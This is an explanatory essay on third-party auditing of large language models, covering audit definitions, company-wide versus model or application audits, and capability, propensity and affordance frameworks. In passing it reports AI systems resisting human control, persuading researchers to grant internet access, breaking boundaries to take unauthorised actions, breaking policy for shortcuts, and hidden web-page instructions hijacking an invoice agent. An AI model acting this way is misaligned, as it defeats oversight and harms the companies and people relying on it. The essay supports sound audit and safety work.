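# Third-Party Audits of Large Language Models and the Assessment of System Risk

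## What is a third-party audit of a language model?

In a third-party audit of a large language model, people outside the company that built it examine the model, the products that run on it and the way the company works. The auditors use evidence, some of it confidential, to check whether the company's claims about safety or security are true, or whether its practices meet a standard. Others, such as a regulator, a hospital choosing software or an insurer setting a premium, can then rely on the auditors' conclusion.

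Outsiders have long checked company accounts, consumer products and food supplies in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than these, although people rely on them more every year. Most outsiders who assess language models have only the access of an ordinary customer, and they test the model without examining the company. Their work is useful, but it is not a full audit.

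### How a model becomes a product

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates a likely continuation. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. Researchers still poorly understand how the weights produce a given answer. An auditor can therefore determine little by reading the code and has to observe what the model does.

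*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

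Next, developers build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Filters that block harmful requests are part of the system, as is scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. Developers then deploy the system to their own staff, to paying customers or to the public, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers keep changing the system after release.

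The same weights can be fairly harmless behind a good filter and dangerous without one. An audit of the bare model may therefore be a poor guide to the product's risk, and auditing only the product may not show what the developer's own staff can do with the model. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment.

### What makes an examination an audit

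*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a "systematic and independent process" of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the results to the people concerned. The entity can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a combination of them.

Brundage and colleagues describe a narrower kind of audit, limited to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. In frontier AI auditing, a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

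Both definitions require independence, which depends on who the examiner is. In a first-party review, the developer's own staff examine the system. A second party has dealings with the developer and a stake in the result, like a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. A third party is an outsider with no such stake. Real cases can be hard to classify. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have assessed each other's systems, and each was both an outsider and a rival. Definitions also vary. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count as third-party anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include employees on the developer's other teams, though they plainly mean to contrast it with internal review.

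The two definitions differ on what evidence an audit requires. Suppose an outsider sends thousands of prompts to a public chatbot and publishes the responses. Mökander and colleagues would call this an adversarial audit, although they prefer audits in which the developer cooperates. Brundage and colleagues would call it an assessment, their general term for any such effort, because they require an audit to use non-public information. They point out that public material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The narrower definition is better for deciding how far to trust a developer, because the broader one gives the same name to two kinds of work that justify very different amounts of confidence.

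An auditor also needs criteria to judge the evidence against. Mökander and colleagues include none in their definition, which fits their call for risk audits as well as compliance audits. A compliance audit compares an entity with existing rules, while in a risk audit the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. The criteria Brundage and colleagues offer are the developer's claims and the requirements of its own policies, the law or good industry practice.

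Finally, the auditor has to report the conclusion to someone. Findings that the developer keeps private may improve the product, but nobody outside the company can rely on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, with a shortened or redacted version for everyone else.

Researchers define "audit" differently. Kim and colleagues use it only for a check on a system's outcomes, usually done after deployment and somewhat punitive. They prefer "assurance" for work that also covers the company's processes, continues throughout development and aims at improvement. They take this distinction from business accounting. Brundage and colleagues also draw on accounting, but they admire how financial auditors combine checks on specific statements with a broader look at internal controls. Their "audit" is therefore close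 to Kim and colleagues' "assurance". What the examiners did is a better guide to the kind of review than the term a report uses.

### One claim, several ways to check it

A developer might announce, "Our model cannot help a novice write working malware", meaning software that damages or breaks into computers. This claim is ambiguous. "Model" could mean the bare weights or the product with its filters. "Cannot" could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has it and refuses. "Help" needs a comparison, since a novice can already find a good deal with a search engine.

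The cheapest check is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For example, the developer might send 300 requests for malicious code and count the answers that work. Suppose none do. If the model's true failure rate were one in a hundred and each request were an independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is decent evidence against a failure rate that high. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the result is very weak evidence against that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the general limit: the lowest failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out falls as 1/n, where n is the number of trials. Ruling out a rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many requests, and no fixed benchmark of practical size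 is enough for very rare failures.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. People or automated agents try something, see how the model responds and adjust. They might rephrase the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or pose as security researchers. A single piece of working malware shows that the model can produce it. Strictly, that does not refute the claim, which is about novices, because the red-teamer is probably an expert. If the team finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the team may have tired before finding a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) observes that the distinction between red-teaming and benchmarks has also become less clear as attackers automate their work. It cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can help prepare for quantitative tests.

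Researchers have to recruit novices to find out how much a model helps them. In an uplift study, they give one group the model and another group a baseline such as ordinary internet access, then compare how many people in each group succeed. If they assign people to the groups at random, the study is a randomized controlled trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials from benchmarks and red-teaming on this point. Neither of those methods randomizes people, so neither can show how much a model changes what people can do. Of the tests discussed here, only the trial addresses the claim as the developer worded it.

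Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies are all evaluations, meaning tests or measurements of what a model or system does. (In the industry, "evals" often means benchmarks alone.) Evaluations produce evidence, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence supports the claim.

In an internal review, the reviewers work for the developer. They can see nearly everything and know whom to ask, but they may feel pressure from colleagues who are waiting to launch the model. Stanford HAI's workshop report, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who objects that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Mökander and colleagues add that decision-makers may ignore internal recommendations that threaten the business.

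A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a set standard. One recent example combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, calls the pairing promising in *Schellman CEO*. A certificate helps a buyer assess the malware claim only if the standard behind it includes tests for malicious code, not just checks on matters such as passwords and staff training.

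An auditor can use all of these and also investigate further. To verify the claim, the auditor would first have the developer specify exactly what it means. The auditor would then examine the test records, including any runs the developer left out of its announcement, and check that the version tested is the version on sale. The auditor might repeat some tests, and try a copy of the model without refusal training to learn whether the model lacks the knowledge or only declines to share it. The auditor could also ask the staff who ran the original tests about any doubts they left out of the written summary.

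Comparing practice with a standard is a different task. If the developer's own safety policy requires a trial with novices before every major release, the auditor would check whether the trial took place and whether the people who approved the release saw the result. The two tasks can give different results. A developer might skip its trial and still happen to have a model that is no use to novices, or it might follow every step of its policy and sell a model that writes malware when a user repeats the request.

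Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to compare against a standard, partly because a company can make verification easy by claiming very little, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". Comparison is only as useful as the standard. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance checks alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, because standards for these models had not yet emerged.

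The auditors' conclusion on the malware claim would probably be narrower than the announcement. They might report that one named version of the model, with its filters on, gave novices no measurable advantage over a search engine in a trial of a certain size, and that they did not examine the version the company's own engineers use.

### Who takes part

The auditee, or party being audited, is usually the developer. The auditor may be a commercial firm or a nonprofit. A legislature may require an audit, a company may commission one from a professional services firm such as Deloitte or KPMG, or a campaigning organisation may start one on its own initiative.

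The standard-setter, which writes the audit criteria, can be a legislature, a standards body, or the company itself when auditors hold it to its own safety policy. There are even fewer rules for the auditors' own work. Krywko (2026) reported in September, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Later that month, the White House and several AI companies reached an accord that calls for outside assessments. Desai complains that it leaves open who is qualified to make them and what independence requires. Desai sells accredited assurance and so has an interest in strict qualifications, but the worry is reasonable because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

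An audit also involves the people who rely on its result, among them customers, investors, insurers, policymakers and the public. They took no part in the audit and can easily read too much into a favourable report. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and reports good news, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

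### From single applications to the makers of general-purpose models

Mökander and colleagues trace AI auditing as a field to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. Early work dealt with single-purpose applications, such as screening job applicants, ranking search results or helping with a diagnosis, and New York City later required independent audits of hiring tools. General-purpose models did not fit this pattern, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it to uses that the developer may never have considered. To address this, Mökander and colleagues proposed linked audits of the developer, the model and the application in 2023, drawing on IT audit, software testing and product certification. By January 2026, the focus had moved to the companies with the strongest models. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Miles Brundage, a former policy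 researcher at OpenAI, had founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged at the time that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". They placed the closest existing work, such as a review by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

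Developers rapidly expanded their promises of outside scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with the right to publish what they find. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

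## Should an audit examine the model, the application or the company?

The answer depends on what people want to know. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its patients needs an audit of that chatbot, while a regulator worried about dangerous models needs an audit of the developer, because the most dangerous model may be one that no customer can use. Mökander and colleagues propose linked audits of the company, the model and the application, in which each auditor uses the others' findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole matters most, and that auditors should judge any single model or product as part of it.

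### Three linked audits

A governance audit covers the company that trains the model. Auditors check whether its management and quality controls can catch the risks specific to language models. They map who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for failures. They also assemble an audit trail, a dated record of the model's intended uses, training data, tests and main design choices. As evidence that management matters, Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the study was published, the companies quickly improved their products, so they could presumably have done so earlier if someone had been checking.

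The company's managers and directors receive the full report, which usually stays confidential. Regulators and the firms that build on the model may receive selected parts. The audit trail gives model auditors a specification to test against. Application auditors learn from the list of intended uses what the developer thinks the model is fit for.

A model audit takes place after pre-training and before release. The model has no single use at that point, so auditors have to choose what to measure. Mökander and colleagues suggest choosing properties that relate to a known social or ethical risk, carry over to products built on the model, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected prompts, truthfulness, and information security, meaning how hard it is to extract personal details or other training data. One test of truthfulness,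 TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including healthcare and politics. That averages about 21 questions per area, so a high overall score is weak evidence of truthfulness in any one area.

Model auditors report what the model can do and where it fails. The developer can use their report to retrain the model or restrict its licence. Application auditors use the report to check whether a product's builders allowed for the model's known weaknesses, and governance auditors can check whether the developer acted on those weaknesses.

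In an application audit, auditors first check that the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer intended. They then study how the product affects people, whatever its purpose, in a test environment before launch and by monitoring it afterwards. Some harms can be measured only in an application. For example, whether a difference in treatment counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country, so people testing the model alone can say little about it. The auditors keep logs of the product's effects and publish at least a summary of their results. The developer can use the logs to revise the model and its documentation, and governance auditors check that it has a procedure for doing so.

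Mökander and colleagues think audits should cover the model, the application and the company that develops the model. They would require governance and model audits of every developer and use application audits more selectively. They would not audit the management of every firm that builds a product, because there are too many such firms. Some problems, such as the way a developer sourced its training data, are easier to fix before other firms build on the model. One argument for auditing only products is that people meet the model only through them. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports critics' claim that restricting models can block useful applications while preventing little harm. It finds many criticisms of model-centred governance compelling but does not try to settle the debate.

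### The case for the whole company

Brundage and colleagues worry about four kinds of "abstraction error". An auditor makes such an error by examining part of a company, perhaps correctly, and treating the result as a conclusion about the whole.

Portfolio blindness happens when auditors examine only a developer's most visible or best-behaved model. Developers run many models at once, including research models, previews for business partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for US national security customers, as an example of systems with fewer guardrails that only some customers can use. An auditor could find that the public Claude is well controlled and still learn nothing about Claude Gov.

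The product can also change while the model's weights stay the same, which is called configuration drift. Suppose auditors test a chatbot that has no internet access, and the company switches on web search a week later. The chatbot can now look up dangerous information that was missing from its training data, so the audit no longer describes the current product. Smaller changes, such as a looser filter or a rule that sends some users to a different model at busy times, can have similar effects. An audit can also describe the wrong product from the start, if the company gives auditors a test copy whose settings never matched the real one.

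An audit that tests a model one chat at a time can miss harm that arises when outputs are combined. Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts every file in a folder and, in a separate chat, for one that installs software on every computer in an office. Both requests are ordinary, but together the two programs could form the core of ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. A model that refuses every explicit request for ransomware would pass a test of single chats even if it had supplied both programs. Agents that chain many steps together raise the same difficulty. Auditors can also overstate the danger if they test a deceptive model without its usual controls.

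Finally, a company may protect its product well but its model weights badly. The public service might have secure logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the weights sit on a poorly guarded internal server. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues point to two known thefts of AI research secrets. A hacker stole secrets from OpenAI, and US authorities arrested a Chinese national living in California over the theft of trade secrets from Google. An audit of either company's chatbot filters would not have prevented these thefts.

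To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance together. Models and systems include everything the company runs, released or not, along with its filters and login controls. For hardware, auditors check how much the company has, how well it guards it, and what it uses it for. A company that cannot account for a large share of its computing may not understand its own activities, or it may be hiding a training run. Governance includes release decisions, responses to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Auditors who know who wrote a safety document, and what pressure that person was under, can better judge how far to trust it.

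Mökander and colleagues' governance audit already covers much of the governance lens. The larger additions are the hardware, the emphasis on models that the company never releases, and the demand that auditors relate their conclusions to the whole company. An audit can still focus on one system, but the auditors should state what would have to be true for that system to represent the rest.

The four errors are good reasons not to draw a broad conclusion from a narrow audit, but weaker reasons to make every audit broad. An auditor who examines one chatbot and reports only on that chatbot has not made an abstraction error, although readers of the report may still make one.

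### Which risks should auditors look for?

Brundage and colleagues focus on risks that auditors can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They sort these risks into four categories and compare them with the companies' own safety policies, two state laws on frontier developers (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code |
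|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, sexual images made without consent | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes critical files; a system resists human control | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Information security | Theft of weights or customer data, sabotage of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis, self-harm | Partly | No | Partly |

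To test the list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as a machine-learning textbook with invented citations. This is a weak test because the database contains only events that somebody noticed and traced to AI, which makes it a poor guide to slow harms and to catastrophes that have not happened yet. Setting minor incidents aside also leaves out cases in which a small harm reaches millions of people.

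The list deliberately leaves out structural risks, which come from the way AI changes society as a whole. People may lose skills as they leave analysis to AI, the economy may change abruptly, and power cuts may do more damage once society depends on AI. Brundage and colleagues did not design their framework for such risks, though they do not oppose auditing them. Mökander and colleagues think political and social reform is a better answer to lost jobs than an audit of the technology. That seems right for audits of a single company, since no auditor could work out how many of a country's translators lost their jobs because of one developer.

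Another complaint is that people who worry about AI catastrophe neglect the harm AI is already doing. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of models, when it reflects human choices about what to name and measure. They argue that framing risk as a technical problem lets technical fixes crowd out questions about rights, responsibility and what victims should receive. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, raises a related concern in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). It warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. That law addressed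 an everyday harm, so focusing on such harms is evidently not enough to make an assessment system effective.

The complaint is only partly fair to Brundage and colleagues, whose categories include fraud, emotional dependence and self-harm. It fits the two state laws better. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws, or with a company safety policy that omits loneliness, would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

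Discrimination is a more serious gap. It comes first in the list of risks that Mökander and colleagues take from earlier research, but Brundage and colleagues do not include it in their examples. An auditor could count it as unintended behaviour, but Brundage and colleagues' description of that category stresses failures that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. One unfair rejection by a hiring tool does not look large-scale unless the auditor counts it together with the tool's other unfair rejections.

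### What a company-wide audit costs and misses

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The most thorough audits, with continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford that, but the intrusion may bother them more than the cost, since the evidence could include board minutes, approval emails, internal messages about safety and informal conversations with employees. Staff who know an auditor will read their messages might stop writing down their doubts, which would leave the auditor with less information.

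In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders. It explains that companies' internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to limit its risks, and that outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate". An assessor working on those terms would have no general right to inspect the company.

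Some supporters of strong outside checks also prefer to focus on the model. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a government would license or designate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for verifiers to examine models with their own tools, in "an independent crash-test of the product", and contrasts this with an audit of a company's paperwork. This is a good argument against auditors who only read documents, but it is less persuasive against Brundage and colleagues, who also want auditors to test systems directly. Test results are useful to a model's users only if the model they receive matches the one tested, and someone has to examine the company to check that.

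A better argument for narrow audits is that people can act on them. CDT (2025) observes that an assessment against a defined standard can strongly motivate specific action, such as requiring a repair or keeping a product off the market. If a chatbot fails a set test, the developer has a specific problem to fix. A weak safety culture may be a more important finding, but it is harder to tell when the company has fixed it.

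The company-wide view also has a gap that more money would not close, because Brundage and colleagues deliberately focus their audits "upstream", on developers, and do not discuss audits of firms that only deploy other companies' models. They expect separate assessments to cover particular industries and high-risk settings. A hospital could therefore read an excellent audit of OpenAI and still not know whether its own chatbot was safe. But they also think an audit of the hospital's supplier would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model or system.

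### A hospital chatbot that passes and fails

Suppose a software firm uses a frontier model to build a chatbot for patients who have just left hospital. Patients describe their symptoms and ask about their medicines. The chatbot looks up answers in the hospital's leaflets and should tell anyone with an urgent symptom to call a nurse.

The model auditors find that the model answers medical questions accurately, rarely invents facts and resists attempts to extract personal data, so they pass it. They also report that it is somewhat less accurate in Spanish than in English.

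The application auditors then send the chatbot 400 messages in which past patients described urgent symptoms, 200 in English and 200 in Spanish. It fails to recommend a nurse for 4 of the English messages (2%) and 24 of the Spanish ones (12%). The auditors trace half of the Spanish failures to an outdated translation of one leaflet and the rest to the model's weaker Spanish. The application fails the audit, although the model auditors' report was accurate. The software firm had received that report but had tested the chatbot only in English.

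The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) argues that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model, the systems built from it and their applications are safe in real-world conditions. In this case, testing the model could not have revealed the old leaflet, because the leaflet was not part of the model. Where the law treats such a chatbot as a medical device, Mökander and colleagues would include the application audit in the tests that devices already undergo.

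The hospital replaces the leaflet and has nurses answer Spanish messages until the software firm has improved the chatbot. The firm sends the auditors' logs to the developer, which adds a clearer warning about Spanish to the model's documentation. After another round of tests, the chatbot passes.

Meanwhile, auditors at the developer discover that the company sometimes replaces the model behind its service without telling customers. A replacement could cause the repaired chatbot to start missing urgent symptoms again, even if the hospital changes nothing. The hospital's auditors would probably not have learned this from 400 test messages, and the developer's auditors would never have seen the leaflet. With both findings, the hospital can insist on notice before the developer changes the model and send the 400 messages again each time.

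## What determines the risk a system poses?

The hospital's chatbot could only give advice. If the software firm had connected it to the prescription system, the same model, with the same weak Spanish, could have changed a patient's medicines. To judge such a product, an auditor needs an account of how a model's abilities, tendencies and access combine to cause harm. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) gives one that starts from the harm and works backward through its causes. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and so stands to gain from more auditing. It focuses on catastrophic risks, leaves out bias and smaller harms, and puts safety ahead of cost and political feasibility.

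### From an effect back to its causes

Auditors ultimately care about effects on the world, such as an emptied bank account or an outbreak of disease. AI systems cause these effects through their behaviour, meaning the outputs or actions they produce and the context in which they produce them.

A system's behaviour depends partly on its affordances, the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to it. Tools such as a web browser are affordances. A system also gains affordances when more people use it or when a company builds it into more of its operations, and it loses some when the developer adds guardrails. A model can have affordances even during training, for example if it learns from live conversations and so already affects real people. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat the usual distinction between training and deployment as a rough proxy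 for affordances, which they consider a more direct cause of risk.

The risk a system poses depends partly on its capabilities and propensities. A capability is something the system could do, and a propensity is its tendency to do one thing rather than another. For example, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had the capability to write discriminatory text but a propensity to refuse. Users could still get such text with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

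Both come from the model's internal structure, the algorithms that its weights and inputs carry out. Someone who understood that structure could answer questions that behavioural tests leave open. For example, if they found that a model contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it could not explain how to make a biological weapon. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was too immature to support such predictions.

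A model's internal structure comes from learning, which includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its prompt while its weights stay the same. A short training run can matter a great deal. One fine-tuning method drastically improved a model's performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in pre-training. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider how much capability any training step, however small, may add.

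What a model learns depends on its training data and on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. Removing dangerous material from the data helps, but a model might still infer how to make a dangerous chemical from information about similar safe ones.

Human decisions about training, deployment, security and governance are at the far end of the chain. Security is included because anyone who steals the weights can give the model any tools they like. Sharkey and colleagues match five kinds of audit to the chain: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance.

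### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can obtain those affordances from where it is. Its contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit "right now given its current set of available affordances" and its current environment. Its reachable capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit with its current affordances plus any others it could eventually make available to itself from its current environment. The sets are nested:

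contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Chatting is among the absolute capabilities of a trained model stored on a disk, but it is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability until someone loads the model into a computer. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a model, such as GPT-4, that cannot add two six-digit numbers. With a web browser, it could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition would be a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

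An auditor who ignores the differences between contextual, reachable and absolute capabilities can mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of ability. Contextual capabilities are what a product can do today. Reachable capabilities matter more for an agent that can sign up for new services, and absolute capabilities also matter more for a model whose weights might be stolen. Sharkey and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are dangerously large if it can persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US security think tank IST, describes several incidents in which models broke through their boundaries without such persuasion and took unauthorised actions against real systems.

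The definition of absolute capabilities is too broad if taken literally. "Any hypothetical set" of affordances could include a laboratory that makes a virus at the press of a button, so any model able to press a button would count as capable of making the virus. Auditors therefore have to decide which affordances are realistic enough to consider.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to process suppliers' invoices. It tries the model as a plain chatbot, then with web browsing, and then as an agent with company credentials. Only the model's access changes between these trials. The weights stay the same, and so does the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), which already explains how to use a browser and the payment software.

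With the plain chatbot, an employee pastes in an invoice, the model picks out the amount and the bank details, and the employee types them into the bank's website. The model can only put text on a screen. Paying a supplier is one of its absolute capabilities, because it could do so if someone gave it access to the bank. It is a reachable capability only if the model could persuade someone to give it that access.

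Browsing lets the model check a supplier's address or look the firm up in a company register. Its reachable capabilities may grow more than its contextual ones, because websites offer other tools, such as calculators and perhaps free email accounts. It still cannot pay anyone from the company's account. But it now reads web pages written by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's.

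As an agent, the model has logins for the company's email, accounting software and bank, so it can pay suppliers immediately. It may also be able to read salary records, which nobody intended, because the accounting login gives access to those too. If the login allows changes to access rights, the agent could give itself more access.

| | Plain chatbot | With web browsing | Agent with company credentials |
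|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and system prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| Absolute capabilities | Same | Same | Same |
| Affordances | An employee who reads the screen | The employee and the web | The employee, the web, email, accounts and bank payments |
| Can it pay a supplier now? | No | No | Yes |
| Could it become able to? | Only if someone gives it access | If someone gives it access or it finds a way in online | It already can, and it may gain wider access |
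| Underlying tendencies | Same | Same | Same, but with more ways to act on them |

Suppose the model misreads the bank details on one invoice in 1,000, and the company receives 5,000 invoices a month. The model then makes about five errors a month in every setting. If the employee who types in the chatbot's answers catches four of them, the company makes one wrong payment. If the agent pays without review, the company makes five and loses about five times as much money, even though the model is equally accurate.

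Real products are rarely this simple, because developers usually change the system prompt when they add a tool. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and reference databases as part of the system, so changing them can change its absolute capabilities. Their example is a model that acquires hacking skills from software documentation in its system prompt. This fits poorly with their definition of absolute capabilities, which covers every hypothetical affordance. If the model could have learned the same skills by reading the documentation online, they were already among its absolute capabilities. The label matters little to an auditor, because the sensible test either way is to give the model the documentation and see what it can do.

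### Why intended use should not set the depth of an audit

Sharkey and colleagues want auditing to be proportional to a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances. They treat these as separate scales, neither of which includes intended use, and call for more auditing when a system rises on either one.

Traditional safety engineers start from a system's intended use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. This works well for a machine that only drives, but a language model learns to do many things that its developer never meant to sell, and its users may want some of them. The invoice agent is intended to pay suppliers, but a fraudster who hijacks it through a web page will not limit it to that use, and neither will anyone who steals the weights. If audits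 were based on intended use, a developer could also narrow its audit by describing a product modestly, whereas an auditor can check directly what a login gives the system access to. A model in training may also have internet access before anyone has decided what product it will become.

Still, auditors cannot ignore how a system is used. One chatbot might recommend films while another tells nurses which patients to treat first. Both run on the same model and only put text on a screen, but a mistake by the nurses' chatbot could kill someone. Sharkey and colleagues could count the hospital's reliance on the chatbot as an affordance, since they include how far a system is integrated into the wider world, but the auditor would then still be considering how the chatbot is used.

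Apollo Research's later paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), advises decision-makers to consider intended use explicitly, as part of a "deployment context" that also includes the environment. An AI system that only transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. This suggests that auditors should examine even a modestly capable model more closely if its intended use is dangerous, but should not examine a highly capable agent with a bank login less closely because its intended use is harmless.

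### Where the chain is weak

Nobody can directly observe a model's absolute capabilities. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) says that current methods can at best prove that dangerous capabilities are present. Two years later, *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no consensus on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be dangerous. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a model would need to be able to copy itself. There is also no agreed way to account for several moderate capabilities that are dangerous together. The *Playbook* therefore recommends focusing on access, which a company can list and restrict today. This is practical, but auditors still need some idea of a model's capabilities to judge what it could do with each kind of access.

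Propensities are harder to establish than capabilities. A single success proves a capability, but to show that a model has no tendency to write malware, testers would need a representative sample of all the situations it might face, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there are very many. Experiments with agents confirm that the situation matters. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes realistic tasks in which agents could gain something by breaking a policy. They rarely did, and violations depended more on how useful or necessary the shortcut was than on how high the stakes were or whether the prompt threatened the model's existence. When the invoice model becomes an agent, it can take shortcuts that the chatbot could not, such as skipping an approval to clear a backlog. Tests of the chatbot would therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behavior.

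Auditors cannot infer from a model's high capability that it will tend to act safely, either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, found that capability and propensity were largely unrelated.

Apollo's definition of propensity has also changed. The 2023 framework counted guardrails as affordances. The *Playbook* defines propensities as what a system tends to do in real-world conditions, including with its safety mechanisms in place. By that definition, the invoice model could have a different propensity in each of its three settings. The newer definition is closer to what customers experience, but it mixes the model's own tendencies with the effects of its filters, which an auditor may want to measure separately.

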